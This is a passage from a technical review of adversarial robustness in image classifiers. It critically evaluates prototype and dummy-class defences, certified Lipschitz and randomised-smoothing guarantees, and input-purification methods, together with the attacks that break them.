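Robust accuracy rose in every case, by 0.4 to 5.6 points on the CIFAR datasets and by 1.5 to 2.7 points on ImageNet. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.1 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10. It fell by 4.4 points for Singh's ImageNet network, whose robust accuracy rose by 1.5 points, and few users would accept that trade.

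Wang's ablation on Xu's network is evidence against distance as the cause of the gains. A plain distance classifier scored 55.1%, 3.2 points below the original linear layer, and also lost 2.0 points on unaltered images. Removing only the dataset prototypes reduced the gain from 2.3 points to 0.1, and removing only the mixer reduced it to 0.5. The full system scored 55.3% with inner products in place of distances. This seems to favour distances, but the inner-product version lacked the per-class offsets that make a linear layer equivalent to a distance rule, so the test compared two different sets of boundaries.

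Wang reports one success for a plain distance classifier, which improved Cui's CIFAR-100 network by 4.6 points. The attack in that test used only cross-entropy, the loss that most often fails against unusual logits.

### Could the test explain the gains?

Hybrid prototypes are hard to attack, even when they aren't robust, because their gradients can be misleading. A small change to an image can make the linear layer switch class, which abruptly moves two batch prototypes. A gradient calculated before the switch may point in the wrong direction. Wang recognised this, and found in early experiments that batch prototypes alone gave only apparent robustness.

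Wang's protocol therefore attacks two substitutes with usable gradients and tests the resulting images on the real system. The substitutes are the original linear layer and a version of the hybrid system that uses softmax probabilities throughout instead of hard choices. The protocol then runs Square Attack, which needs no gradients, directly on the real system. The reported robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks.

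This is a more careful test than most new classifiers receive, but it could still overestimate the gains. An adversarial image that fools a substitute but not the real system counts as a success for the defence, even though a slightly different image might have fooled both. Square Attack alone is a weak check, because it was the least effective of AutoAttack's four attacks on Mądry and colleagues' network. Reporting the lowest accuracy over several attacks also gives a higher figure than AutoAttack's rule, which counts an image as robust only if every attack on it fails.

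To save computation, Wang ran the attack for 40 steps instead of 100, left out FAB and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Wang estimates that this raises all the accuracies by about 0.5 points. The before-and-after comparison is fair only if the lighter attack misses as many adversarial examples on the new system as on the old one, which is doubtful for a system with unreliable gradients. With 2,500 test images, the gain of 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 amounts to ten images.

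The dependence on the batch causes further problems. Wang fine-tunes with batches of 64 images. In a batch of 64 ImageNet images, the linear layer can predict at most 64 of the 1,000 classes, so at least 936 classes have no batch prototype. When it assigns only one image to a class, the batch prototype of that class is the image's own features. The hybrid system can therefore treat the linear layer's choice differently from other classes, and its answer for an image can change with the other images in the batch. Testers should shuffle the images, because a batch with many images of one class would provide extra information about the label. RobustBench requires a classifier to give the same output for the same input, so it would exclude the system in this form.

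A stronger attack could hold the prototypes fixed for one step, so that the final decision is an ordinary nearest-centroid rule with usable gradients. The attacker could then target that rule much as Tramèr and colleagues attacked the centre loss, recalculating the prototypes after each step. Averaging over random sets of companion images would make the attack work in more than one batch.

MeanSparse shows why such a test matters. It also modifies a robust network after training, and its gains under AutoAttack were of similar size. All three vanished when testers adapted the attack, as the results from RobustBench and its CIFAR-100 leaderboard show:

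| Base network | Robust accuracy | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Peng, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Zekai Wang, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Unequal training also weakens Wang's comparison. The new module received extra adversarial training, while the linear layers stayed as published. This training used a loss from Cui and colleagues' work, and the largest gain came on Jia's network, which had been trained with a different method. Fine-tuning the ordinary linear layer in the same way would show how much of the gain comes from the training. Without that control and a stronger attack, the reported gains do not show that the new classifier is more robust.

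### Dummy classes

Another approach adds a dummy class for each of the K real classes, so the final layer has 2K outputs. Training teaches the network to assign unaltered images of class y to the real class y and attacked ones to the dummy class K + y. In use, the network counts either answer as y. The aim is to relax ordinary adversarial training, which requires the same output for both versions of an image and often reduces accuracy on unaltered ones.

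An attack succeeds only if some other class beats both outputs for the correct label:

max(s_y, s_{K+y}) < max over i ∉ {y, K+y} of s_i

Standard attacks change the input to make any other output larger than s_y, and the dummy class is usually the easiest to raise. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5, its dummy 4 and the best other class 1. An attack that changes these to 3, 6 and 2 meets that objective, but the network still gives the correct label because it counts a dummy prediction as the original class.

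Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, designed an attack that lowers both outputs. Its loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy terms, one for the real class and one for the dummy:

L = α CE(s, y) + (1 − α) CE(s, K + y), with α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(s_y − s_{K+y})))

The larger of the two logits receives the larger weight, and the constant c sets how sharply the weight shifts. When Yu and colleagues made c so large that the attack worked on only one output at a time, the attack became weaker. They also divided the logits by the gap between the two largest, which prevents the softmax from saturating.

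They tested three networks that other researchers had trained with dummy classes, each using a different kind of adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255. The strongest version of the new attack uses 1,000 steps and also targets particular wrong classes.

| Training with dummy classes | Unaltered | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
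|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 88.81 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| MART | 80.65 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
| Consistency training | 89.51 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |

On the first network, three steps of the new attack lowered accuracy more than the full AutoAttack did. A figure caption in the same paper gives slightly different accuracies for this network, 56.80% and 26.42%, but they support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-100, the network's accuracy fell from 25.20% to 10.55%.

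Dummy classes may have made this network less robust. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, report that the same architecture, a ResNet-18, reached 44.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.04% on unaltered images with ordinary adversarial training. The network with dummy classes was therefore 3.8 points more accurate on unaltered images but about 15 points less accurate under attack, although the two groups may have trained their networks somewhat differently. A likely reason is that the attacks used in training had the same weakness as those used in testing. If they mostly pushed images towards the dummy class, the network had little practice against attacks that avoid it.

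### A simplex arrangement for unbalanced data

A simplex arrangement may help most where ordinary training arranges the classes badly, which can happen when some classes have far more training images than others. The common classes then dominate the loss, and the weight vectors of the rare classes can end up close together.

Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, add a penalty that pushes the weight vectors apart. If G is the table of inner products between all pairs of class weights, the penalty is

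‖G − aI − b11ᵀ‖²

where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ a matrix of ones. It is zero when all the weight vectors have the same length and every pair has the same inner product, as in a simplex. A second part of the method changes the attack during training. A small generator learns what the features of each class usually look like, and the training attack pays a penalty for producing features far from them.

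They tested the method on versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet in which the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest. They used two attacks, 20-step PGD and AutoAttack. Both are reasonable tests because the finished network is an ordinary softmax classifier with usable gradients. The table gives the CIFAR-100 results in per cent. Balanced robust accuracy gives every class equal weight, and both robust accuracy columns use AutoAttack.

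| Training | Unaltered | Robust | Balanced robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.1 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| With simplex penalty | 56.5 | 28.6 | 21.8 |
| With constraint on the attack | 56.3 | 27.6 | 19.4 |
| With both | 62.3 | 34.6 | 27.4 |

The simplex penalty alone added 2.7 points of robust accuracy and 4.5 points of balanced robust accuracy, without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. The larger balanced gain is consistent with the penalty mainly helping rare classes. With 100 classes, the angles in a simplex are barely wider than the right angles of an orthogonal arrangement, so the benefit must come from correcting a poor arrangement.

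The complete method's results are harder to explain. Its two parts add 2.7 and 1.7 points separately but 8.7 together, and accuracy on unaltered images rises by 6.2 points although neither part alone raises it by more than 0.4. The absolute figures are also surprisingly high. Xian and colleagues report a balanced robust accuracy of 27.4% with their default ResNet-18, using an unbalanced training set of about 11,000 images if the largest class kept all its 500. Gonçalves and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of only 21.26% with the full 50,000. The smaller gain from the simplex penalty is more believable, but both gains need replication.

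Xian and colleagues support the penalty with a theorem that is false as stated. They claim that a prediction cannot change under any perturbation smaller than sin(θ/2)/L, where θ is the smallest angle between two weight vectors and L is the feature extractor's Lipschitz constant. Their proof assumes that all features lie a certain distance from the boundary. But features halfway between two weight vectors are on the boundary, however large the angle is, and an arbitrarily small perturbation can change their class. Their corollary avoids this mistake. For weight vectors of length 1, it guarantees that the prediction stays the same within a radius of at least the logit gap divided by 2L, so the guarantee protects an image only if its features have a margin.

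TRADES networks are robust without neural collapse, so the gains also do not show that robustness requires a simplex. The simplex penalty is best understood as a remedy for unbalanced data.

### Gains from data, size and training

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by almost 30 points since Mądry and colleagues' network, and most of the large gains came without changing the final layer or its loss. The table compares several changes at 8/255. The figures for the WideResNets come from RobustBench, those for the vision transformers from Wu and colleagues, and those for the activation module from Gonçalves and colleagues. All except Wang's were measured with AutoAttack or a stronger evaluation.

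| Change | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training images | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14 | 65.87 |
| 50 million synthetic images instead of 1 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20 | 70.69 |
| Three times as much training | ViT-B/2 | 71.31 | 72.52 |
| A larger network | ViT-B/2 to ViT-L/2 | 71.31 | 72.17 |
| A larger network and five times as much training | ViT-B/2 to ViT-L/2 | 71.31 | 74.97 |
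| A module that rescales activations | ResNet-18 | 44.28 | 47.28 |
| Hybrid prototypes, smallest gain | Zekai Wang's network | 71.3 | 72.9 |
| Hybrid prototypes, largest gain | Jia's network | 58.0 | 63.6 |

The second row overstates the effect of quantity alone, because the later network also used images from a better generator. But Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images in the training data while keeping the network and training length fixed. Without synthetic images, their smaller transformer was 56.85% accurate under 40 steps of PGD and 77.16% accurate on unaltered images. When synthetic images made up 90% of the training data, the figures were 73.77% and 94.40%. More data improved both kinds of accuracy, whereas hybrid prototypes improved one but reduced the other on CIFAR-10.

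Small networks benefit less from extra data. RobustBench lists a PreActResNet-18 with 56.66% robust accuracy after training with 1 million synthetic images, and another with 58.50% after training with 100 million. The choice of images also matters. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found that removing the hardest images partway through training raised accuracy on new images, and that the gain was larger under adversarial training than under ordinary training. They suggest that an adversarially trained network fits such images only by memorising their labels.

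The activation module works inside the feature extractor and adds about as much robustness as the better classifier changes. Gonçalves and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by 9.5 points under 20 steps of PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, which is another reason to distrust gains measured with PGD alone.

Changes to the final layer do have the advantage of needing little compute. Wang fine-tuned the new module on a single graphics card, while Bartoldson and colleagues' network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. If a gain of even two points held up under a properly adapted attack, it would take far less compute than the same gain from a larger network.

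## Defences with a proved guarantee

A better attack can shrink a robustness gain measured with earlier attacks. A correct proof of the kind described here remains valid whatever attacks come later, because it shows that no perturbation of a given image up to a stated size changes the predicted class. That size is the image's certified radius.

Certified accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, as *LiST* (2026) notes. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports both for a CIFAR-10 network at an L2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14. Accuracy under a PGD attack was 69.2%, and certified accuracy was 58.4%. For the 10.8% of images that make up the difference, PGD found no adversarial example,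 but the proof did not rule one out.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes being robust from being provably robust. A network may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. Conversely, a linear classifier has an exact formula for its input margin, but that margin may be tiny. A certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is right. If a network confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate proves that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image.

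### The Lipschitz-margin guarantee

Because exact robustness is hard to compute, most practical proofs rely on a bound. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) uses only L, a Lipschitz constant of the whole network from pixels to logits in Euclidean distance, and M, the difference between the largest and second-largest logits.

A change δ to the image moves the vector of logits by at most L‖δ‖. Suppose the top logit falls by a and a rival rises by b. Then a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖², and the gap between them shrinks by a + b. This sum is largest when a and b are equal, at L‖δ‖/√2 each, so the gap shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖. The predicted class therefore cannot change as long as

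‖δ‖ < M / (√2 L)

With M = 0.8 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.8/1.41, or 0.57, which exceeds the standard L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. If L is 50 and M is unchanged, the radius is only 0.011.

The simplest way to find a valid L is to multiply the constants of the individual layers, but the product is usually far too large to be useful. The bounds that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet's layers multiply to about 790,000, so even a lead of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.000009.

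### Why class separation helps once the gain is bounded

Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a tighter guarantee that uses the final layer's weights. If L_f is a Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor alone and y is the predicted class, the prediction cannot change as long as

‖δ‖ < min over i ≠ y of (s_y − s_i) / (L_f ‖w_y − w_i‖)

The guaranteed input margin is the feature margin divided by L_f. The approximate formula for the input margin has the same form but divides by the gain at one image. Because L_f limits the gain at every image, dividing by it gives a proved bound instead of an approximation. Unlike Hess and colleagues' bound, this guarantee needs only the unaltered image.

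The tighter formula helps most when two classes have similar weight vectors. For example, the vectors might be (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), with a lead of 0.8 and L_f = 1. The final layer's Lipschitz constant is then 1.34, so the first formula gives a radius of 0.8/(1.41 × 1.34) = 0.42. The vectors are only 0.63 apart, so the second formula gives 0.8/0.63 = 1.26. The first radius is smaller because its formula allows for one logit falling while the other rises, even though these two logits mostly move together.

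For a given lead, then, similar weight vectors give a larger radius. But they also make a large lead harder to achieve. Suppose the weight vectors have length 1 and the features have length r and point exactly along the correct one. If the nearest rival is at an angle θ, the gap is r(1 − cos θ), the weight vectors are 2 sin(θ/2) apart, and the certified radius is

r sin(θ/2) / L_f

With r = 1 and L_f = 1, the radius grows from 0.5 at 60 degrees to 0.71 at 90 degrees and 1 at 180 degrees. Because L_f is fixed, the gain cannot cancel this increase, which is what happened in the centre-loss network.

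A bound on the extractor also limits how far apart the features of different classes can be. With L_f = 1, the features of two images can be no further apart than the images themselves. Leino and colleagues prove a related limit for any classifier. If it is robust within ε at two images that it assigns to different classes, those images must be more than 2ε apart.

### Training for a larger radius

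Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training adds √2 cL to every wrong logit before computing the loss, where c is the radius the user wants and L is the network's Lipschitz constant. With c = 0.5 and L = 1, the addition is 0.71, so a correct logit with a lead of 0.8 still leads by 0.09. If L is 50 instead, the addition is 35, and the loss stays high until training widens the lead or lowers L. Estimating L at each step takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch.

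In a small network for 28 × 28 images, this training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, slightly more than the median size of the perturbations that fooled the same network after ordinary training (0.97). The guarantee was much weaker for a 16-layer network that read house numbers from street photographs, covering a radius of only about 0.03 for half the test images. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack at an L2 budget of 0.5, however, that network's accuracy was 55.11%, compared with 20.98% for an ordinary network with weight decay. The attack ran for 100 steps without restarts and may have missed some adversarial examples, but much of the gap between the guarantee and the attack result probably comes from a loose bound on L.

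Leino and colleagues put the certificate into the network's output. Their GloRo networks have one extra class, which means "cannot certify", with the logit

max over i ≠ y of (s_i + εK_i)

where y is the class with the largest ordinary logit and K_i is a Lipschitz constant of the gap s_y − s_i. Suppose the two largest logits are 2.0 and 1.2 and ε is 36/255. If K_i is 1.41, the extra logit is 1.4, and the network returns its top class. If K_i is 71, the extra logit is 11.2, and the network refuses to answer. The extra class is never the correct label, so ordinary cross-entropy penalises every image that the network doesn't both classify correctly and certify.

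On CIFAR-10, the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was above ten million for an ordinary network and 15.8 for a GloRo network. The GloRo network classified 77.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network, but the ordinary network's certified accuracy was zero. An attacker can still make a GloRo network refuse to classify an image. If the image's certified radius is exactly ε, a change of size ε cannot produce a wrong class, but it can move the image to a point where the proof no longer holds. To rule out refusals as well, the original image needs a certified radius of 2ε.

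### Layers that cannot amplify

Many later networks are designed so that every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1. They use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so a stack of them neither amplifies a perturbation nor shrinks the gradients used in training. Many replace ReLU with an activation that sorts pairs of values, which also preserves length.

Early networks of this type also required the final layer's weight vectors to be at right angles. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, argue that this hinders learning when there are many classes, because turning one vector forces all the others to turn. They kept each vector's length at 1, left its direction free and used the tighter guarantee. On CIFAR-100, this raised a 15-layer network's certified accuracy at 36/255 by 4.71 percentage points and its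 accuracy on unaltered images by 4.80. The extractor's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 with either final layer, so this is unusually direct evidence that a better final layer helps when the gain is controlled separately.

Singla and colleagues also changed the loss, subtracting a multiple of the certified radius for every correctly classified image. They did this because once cross-entropy is small, a larger lead for the correct class barely reduces it further. Together with a new activation function, this change raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255 by 5.81 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.29 points.

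### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design up to two billion parameters. It keeps the matrices orthogonal as it updates them, and replaces convolutions with a step that shifts some of the features to neighbouring positions. The table compares its networks with BRONet (Lai and colleagues, 2025), giving accuracy in per cent, with L2 budgets. Unlike the Tiny-ImageNet networks, the CIFAR networks were trained on extra synthetic images.

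| Dataset | Network | Unaltered | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

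These figures are not comparable with RobustBench's 73.71% at an L∞ budget of 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, that budget allows changes with a Euclidean (L2) length of up to 1.74, while the largest budget in the table is 0.42. A guarantee at an L2 radius of 0.42 covers L∞ changes of up to just under 2/255. The adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues is a closer comparison, with 70.90% accuracy under attack at an L2 budget of 0.5. LipNeXt does slightly better on unaltered images, but its proved accuracy is only 55.8%, at a smaller budget.

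Certified defences reduce ordinary accuracy modestly on CIFAR-10, where the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%, but greatly on ImageNet. The largest LipNeXt network is 57.0% accurate on unaltered ImageNet images and has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. A version trained for an L2 radius of 1 is 41.0% accurate on unaltered images and has a certified accuracy of 22.4%. By comparison, the adversarially trained transformer by Xu and colleagues is 78.5% accurate on unaltered images. Transformers are hard to certify because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

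More data brought large gains, as it did with adversarial training. Synthetic images raised one LipNeXt network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.3% to 54.9% at a radius of 108/255. Without those images, quadrupling the number of parameters lowered certified accuracy from 45.9% to 43.3%, although accuracy on unaltered images rose. Size helped more on a larger dataset of 400 ImageNet classes, where making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% at a radius of 1.

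A certificate is valid only if the code correctly implements the mathematics. In *Orthogonium*, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) tested existing code for orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers and found critical errors. If a layer's true Lipschitz constant is above 1, certificates that assume it is 1 may be wrong.

### Nearest prototypes and sparse projections

Some simple classifiers have an exact guarantee. Suppose a rule assigns each image to the nearest of several prototypes, one per class, by Euclidean distance between pixels. If the image is at distance d_1 from its own prototype c_1 and d_2 from another prototype c_2, its distance to the boundary between them is

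(d_2² − d_1²) / (2‖c_1 − c_2‖)

The smallest such distance over all the other classes is the input margin. For distances of 3 and 5 and prototypes that are 4 apart, the formula gives (25 − 9)/8, or 2. The triangle inequality gives a simpler bound, (d_2 − d_1)/2, which is only 1 here but holds for any measure of distance. Pixel distance doesn't reliably reflect what a photograph shows, so a rule for complex images would normally compare learned features. The guaranteed margin for the image is then the margin in feature space divided by L_f, as for a softmax classifier.

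In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) derive exact certificates for a linear classifier on top of a linear projection P of the pixels. The projection's Jacobian is P everywhere, so the formula for the input margin is exact with P in place of J. As before, its denominator is a Euclidean length for L2 and a sum of absolute values for L∞. They compare principal component analysis, which projects onto the directions of greatest variance, with a sparse version in which each direction uses only a few pixels.

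Their argument for sparsity works better for L∞ than for L2. In their formulation, each row of P has length 1 with either method. The absolute values in a row sum to 28 if it is spread evenly over all 784 pixels, but only to about 6.3 if it is spread evenly over 5% of them. If a classifier used only one row, replacing the dense row with the sparse one at the same margin would make the L∞ radius about 4.5 times as large but leave the L2 radius unchanged.

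The experimental results are consistent with this, since the sparse version's advantage was largest under L∞ attacks. With a one-step attack of size 0.1 on MNIST, it stayed above 95% accuracy, while the standard version fell below 80%. But Steunou and colleagues tested only MNIST digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and frogs. They also used a network with two hidden layers on top of the projection, which the exact certificates don't cover, and they reported no certified accuracies.

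### A certificate for features, not images

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, also offer a certificate. Their training method gives each class its own block of features and penalises activity outside the correct block. With 512 features and 100 classes, for example, each class gets five. They state that no change smaller than

τ = min over k ≠ y of (w_y·h) / ‖w_y − w_k‖

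can alter the prediction, where h is the feature vector. The proof adds the change to h, so τ is a feature margin and not a radius around the image. It also assumes that the features and weight vectors lie entirely within their own blocks, which the penalty encourages but doesn't guarantee.

To certify an image, we would have to divide τ by a Lipschitz constant L_f of the extractor. With τ = 5, the certified radius is 5 if L_f = 1, but only 0.00005 if L_f = 100,000. CCAR doesn't control L_f, so its certificate doesn't rule out an imperceptible adversarial change. Like any feature margin, τ also depends on the scale of the features.

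In tests on 100 ImageNet classes, CCAR did better than ordinary training under random noise and one-step attacks, but about the same under 20 steps of PGD. It was much more successful against wrong training labels. With 90% label noise on CIFAR-100, CCAR's accuracy was 74.21%, compared with 52.74% for cross-entropy.

### Randomised smoothing

An input-side defence can also have a guarantee. Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If the probability of that class under the noise is p, and p is above one half, the certified L2 radius is

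σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. *RRISE* (2026) attributes the result to Cohen and colleagues (2019).

The proof considers the worst possible network. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The vote share falls furthest if the network's region for the class ends at a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards it. In that case the share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5, a share of 60% gives a radius of 0.13, 90% gives 0.64 and 99% gives 1.16.

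The formula again divides a margin by a Lipschitz constant. The margin is Φ⁻¹(p), which can provably fall by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the image. Smoothing bounds the sensitivity of the whole system without changing any layer. It works with any base classifier, including an ordinary softmax network, with or without a denoiser (such as a diffusion model) in front of it. But the base classifier has to recognise noisy images, or p will be too low. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but usually lowers p.

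Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from noisy copies of the image and uses a lower confidence bound. If we accept a 0.1% risk of error and all 100 copies get the same class, the bound on p is 93.3%, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.75. With 100,000 copies that all get the same class, the bound is 99.993% and the radius is 1.9. The certificate is probabilistic because the bound can be wrong, and at a 0.1% risk, up to ten false certificates per 10,000 images would not be surprising.

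Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with up to 100,000 samples each took more than 1,500 hours of graphics-card time, according to *RRISE*. In Leino and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, smoothing had a higher certified accuracy than GloRo at 36/255 (64.2% against 58.4%) but a lower accuracy on unaltered images (74.1% against 77.0%). Certifying the whole test set took over ten hours with smoothing and 0.4 seconds with GloRo. LipNeXt has since reached a certified accuracy of 81.7% at 36/255, but with a much larger network and synthetic data, so the two results don't show which method is better.

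Recent work tries to reduce the computation that smoothing needs. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then calibrates those predictions once so that the radii are valid with high probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that runs on small devices, and reports certified accuracies of 75.7% and 77.0% on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3, using uniform noise instead of Gaussian. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values, so an L1 radius of 3 guarantees safety only within an L2 radius of 0.054. That is less than half the smallest budget in the LipNeXt table.

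## Defences that clean or transform the input

If the preprocessing step g removes the perturbation, the feature extractor cannot amplify it. The same step can protect any network that takes the same kind of image, without retraining it.

Cleaning the input adds computation to every classification, whereas a new final layer hardly slows a network down. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) report in *NADD* that a purifier built on a diffusion model takes about 4 seconds per ImageNet photograph on an H100 graphics card, and that an elaborate version takes 47 seconds. Preprocessing also alters unattacked images, which can make the classifier less accurate on them. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tested a WideResNet-28-10 on 510 unattacked CIFAR-10 images. It was 95.1% accurate on its own, 89.0% after one pass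 through a diffusion purifier, and 93.3% when they averaged its outputs over 50 passes.

Preprocessing with a function g replaces the Jacobian J in the margin formula with JG, where G is the Jacobian of g. This helps if g shrinks changes in the directions to which the network is most sensitive. Suppose a score is 3a − 2b for two neighbouring pixels a and b. An attacker who may move each pixel by ε raises a and lowers b, which changes the score by 5ε. A filter that replaces both pixels with their average cancels this perturbation. But the filtered score is (a + b)/2, so an attacker who knows about the filter can raise both pixels and change the score by ε. The filter therefore cuts the sensitivity to a fifth. It also discards the difference between the pixels, which the network may need for ordinary images.

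### Compression, filtering and other fixed transformations

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five transformations on ImageNet:

- averaging the predictions for 30 random crops of the image
- rounding the pixel values to 3 bits
- JPEG compression
- total variation minimisation, which keeps a random half of the pixels and fills in the smoothest image consistent with them
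- quilting, which rebuilds the image from a million small patches of unaltered photographs

An ordinary ResNet-50, which gets 76% of unaltered images right, classified 40 to 60% of the adversarial images correctly with cropping and 30 to 40% with total variation minimisation or quilting. The best defence stopped 60% of attacks by someone who knew the network's weights and 90% of black-box attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists two drawbacks: total variation minimisation has to solve an optimisation problem for every image, and quilting lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

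Neither kind of attacker knew about the transformation. Guo and colleagues expected the two transformations they favoured, total variation minimisation and quilting, to withstand an attacker who did know, because both are random and have no usable derivative. Athalye and colleagues showed that an attacker can easily get around both obstacles. For a step without a useful derivative, the attacker runs the real transformation forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Since the transformation g leaves the input roughly unchanged, g(x) ≈ x, the simplest approximation is the identity function. For a random step, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

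Rounding to 3 bits shows why an attacker can compute gradients as if the transformation left the input unchanged. Rounding moves each pixel to one of eight levels, about 0.14 apart. Its true derivative is zero almost everywhere, so PGD would make no progress using it. If the pixel values are evenly spread, a perturbation of 8/255, or 0.031, moves only about 22% of pixels to another level, but each of those changes by the full 0.14. The average change is still 0.22 × 0.14, or about 0.031, so rounding hardly reduces the attacker's total effect on a linear score.

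JPEG compression is no better as a defence. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked a ResNet-50 through a smooth version of the JPEG algorithm, reducing its ImageNet accuracy to 5.19% and 0.24% at perturbation limits of 4/255 and 8/255, respectively.

### The sparse Fourier defence

Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, designed a defence against attackers who may change a few pixels by any amount, the L0 setting. A small number of cosine waves reproduces most natural images well, which is also why JPEG works. An altered image y is then roughly the sum of an image x made of k waves and an error e in t pixels. The algorithm starts with both estimates at zero and repeats two steps:

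1. Subtract the last estimate of e from y, and keep the k strongest waves as the new estimate of x.
2. Subtract the last estimate of x from y, and keep the t largest pixel differences as the new estimate of e.

The classifier trains on images reduced in the same way, with k = 40 for MNIST's 784 pixels.

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The correction raised accuracy to 72.8% on MNIST and 85.7% on Fashion-MNIST. Bafna and colleagues made the test easier by giving the algorithm the number of pixels the attack had changed in each image.

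They also proved that the algorithm closely recovers the strongest waves when t is small compared with n/k, where n is the number of pixels. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, but the proof requires 3√(kt/n) to be at most about 0.19. For a single changed pixel in an MNIST digit, this value is already 0.68, so the guarantee doesn't cover these experiments.

Bafna and colleagues made their adversarial images for the classifier alone and then checked whether the algorithm repaired them. They considered the algorithm non-differentiable, so they thought it unclear how anyone could attack the whole system. Tramèr and colleagues, who retested it as one of thirteen defences, found that it was differentiable throughout. They rewrote it in software that calculates gradients automatically, put it in front of the classifier and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on the combination. The attack had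 to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network, so the defence had no measurable effect against an attacker who knew about it.

One of the original results should have raised doubts earlier. The reported accuracy on MNIST was still 77.7% after a different attack changed 55 pixels, although Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) found that changing 25 can be enough to alter how people read a digit.

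### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses such a model to clean an image before classification:

1. It shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds Gaussian noise n, giving √α x + √(1 − α) n.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps. Each step moves the image towards more probable images and usually adds a little fresh noise.
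3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

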